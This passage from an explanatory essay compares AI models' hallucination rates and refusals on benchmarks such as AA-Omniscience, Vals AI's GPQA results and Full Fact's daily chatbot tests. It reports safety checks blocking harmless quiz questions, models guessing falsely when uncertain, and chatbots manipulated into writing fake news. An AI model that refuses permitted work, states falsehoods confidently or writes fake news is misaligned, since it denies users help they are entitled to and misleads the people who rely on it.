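Comparing models from the same company is more useful than comparing models from different companies, because the former probably share more of their training. Several models that Anthropic released in 2026 have scores on version 1 of the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, up 14 points from Opus 4.8, because it answered more often when it was uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives rates of 63.6% for Fable 5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.1.

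Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5, but its accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model didn't get right gives 22.0 wrong answers per 100 questions for Fable 5 and 23.8 for Fable 5.1. The newer model therefore gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the two models' net scores were level despite the higher hallucination rate.

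The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is much larger, and it counts against the idea that harmlessness brings accuracy. Fable 5 is more guarded, since Anthropic lets Opus 4.8 handle requests that Fable 5's safety checks flag. Yet on questions it didn't answer correctly, Fable 5 was far more likely than Opus 4.8 to give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer. It also had the highest net score of any model when it came out in June, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes to its accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate.

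This doesn't show that stricter safety made Fable 5 guess. The two models differ in many other ways, and a check that redirects requests may not change what the model learned in training. But Anthropic's hallucination rates rose as its precautions grew, and they would probably have fallen if learning to avoid harm taught models not to state falsehoods.

### How safety checks distort accuracy scores

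Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 redirected 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to Opus 4.8, so its published score partly reflects an older model's answers. These were quiz questions, and almost none of them can have been attempts to cause harm.

If Anthropic had refused those questions, Fable 5 would have had a lower accuracy score but also a lower hallucination rate, because the test counts a refusal as not attempting the question. If the redirected questions had the same mix of right and wrong answers as the rest, refusing them would reduce both by 9%, cutting accuracy from 65.4% to 59.5% and wrong answers from 22.0% to 20.0%. The hallucination rate would fall from 63.6% to about 49%, even though the model's knowledge and its ability to recognize gaps in that knowledge would be the same.

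Refusals can affect other tests far more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. With the fallback switched on, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th, so the safety checks must have stopped it from answering at least 37 of every 100 questions. Its overall score across all of Vals AI's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

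The two GPQA scores are useful for different purposes. The higher score is closer to what someone gets from Anthropic's product with the fallback on. The lower score is what a chemistry student would get from Fable 5 alone, and it reflects a safety policy more than knowledge of chemistry. Someone comparing models needs to know which score a company has reported.

### Refusing to help and telling the truth

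Accuracy tests and refusal tests use different questions and scales, so a score of 0.93 on one can't be compared with 79% on the other. Only the models' rankings can be compared. GPT-5 had the best refusal score of the eight models that the Future of Life Institute listed in 2025. When AA-Omniscience came out that November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 second to Grok 4 on accuracy and found the lowest hallucination rates among Claude models. GPT-5 ranked high on both refusal and accuracy, so the two qualities weren't opposed, but it led only on refusal.

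Two tests from August 2026 show the difference more directly, because both concern false news. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked popular chatbots questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (Sood, 2026) reports an investigation in which leading chatbots could still be made to write convincing fake news, and ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate.

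When a user asks whether a story is true, the chatbot needs to have the facts and state them. When a user asks for a fake article, the chatbot may be able to identify the story as false and still fail by writing it. Better factual knowledge wouldn't prevent this, and could make the article more convincing by getting the background details right. Refusing every request for fake news also wouldn't make a chatbot better at recognising a false story when someone asked about one.

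Developers' principles also treat accuracy and harmlessness separately. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, treats wrong dosages separately from dangerous instructions. Following the principles on truthfulness doesn't guarantee a good score on AA-Omniscience either. A model can follow Anthropic's rule on sincerity and still have a high hallucination rate, if it rates its guesses as probably true. Anthropic also asks for calibration, which is a more demanding standard but doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that accompanied each guess with "I'm only 30% sure" could be perfectly calibrated, but a strict grader might still mark most of those guesses wrong.

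### Testing the products people use

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, but most people use products that can also search the web. In HalluHard, search sharply reduced false claims on some subjects, so models may rank differently when they can search. Artificial Analysis also asks each question only once, so its results don't show whether a model would give the same answer if asked again.

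For ten weeks in 2026, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. Some questions were simple, and others were about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* explains that its fact checkers scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Civic responsibility, which covers balance on democratic questions and not amplifying misinformation, is the closest of these criteria to harmlessness.

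Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation in the sensitive civic questions. The weaknesses were in more ordinary matters. Some chatbots presented outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as current. Several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. For example, an answer that adults have to pay for prescriptions would be right for most people in England but wrong in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers clearly changed over time, and one model stopped giving coherent answers.

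We would expect this pattern if developers work hardest on subjects that look dangerous. A question about a benefit or a prescription doesn't look dangerous, but a wrong answer can cost someone money they are entitled to. With only 22 questions, the pattern could also be due to chance. Or questions about well-known false claims may be easier to answer correctly because so many web pages debunk those claims.

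Other results from Full Fact were worse. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims in a trial earlier in 2026. Full Fact also reports that xAI's Grok said footage of a fire in Glasgow was from Tel Aviv, and that a police video of a rally in London showed an anti-lockdown protest from 2020. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in the spring. Full Fact's examples may involve other versions of Grok, but they also involve a different kind of task, since a model that avoids false answers when recalling facts from text can still get a video's location wrong.

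The product around a model can matter as much as the model. In NPR and NewsGuard's test, the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's version, AI Overviews, has 2.5 billion users a month, according to a Google figure cited by Full Fact. A summary has to compress a few search results into a short paragraph, usually quickly and with little computation, so it may repeat a false page that a chatbot with more time would flag. If that is the reason, more training in harmlessness would do little for the summaries, while better sources or a slower check might help a lot.

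Professional users have started to demand their own tests. Artificial Analysis tests models on 120 legal tasks, such as writing a memo from a set of case documents, in a benchmark built with the software company Harvey. Three grading models mark each piece of work against a list of 44 to 90 requirements. Another pair of checks looks for statements that contradict the documents or have no basis in them. One model lists possible fabrications, and another tries to rule out each one. If any serious fabrication remains, the task scores zero, however many requirements the work meets. The checks only compare the work with the client's documents, so a memo that cites a nonexistent court ruling could still pass.

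Artificial Analysis and Harvey made the rule this strict because of feedback from experts. When experts in Harvey's studies chose between two otherwise thorough answers, hallucinations were a main factor. Training a model on experts' preferences might therefore make it more accurate, unlike training on the ratings of the ordinary users in Nahar and colleagues' study.
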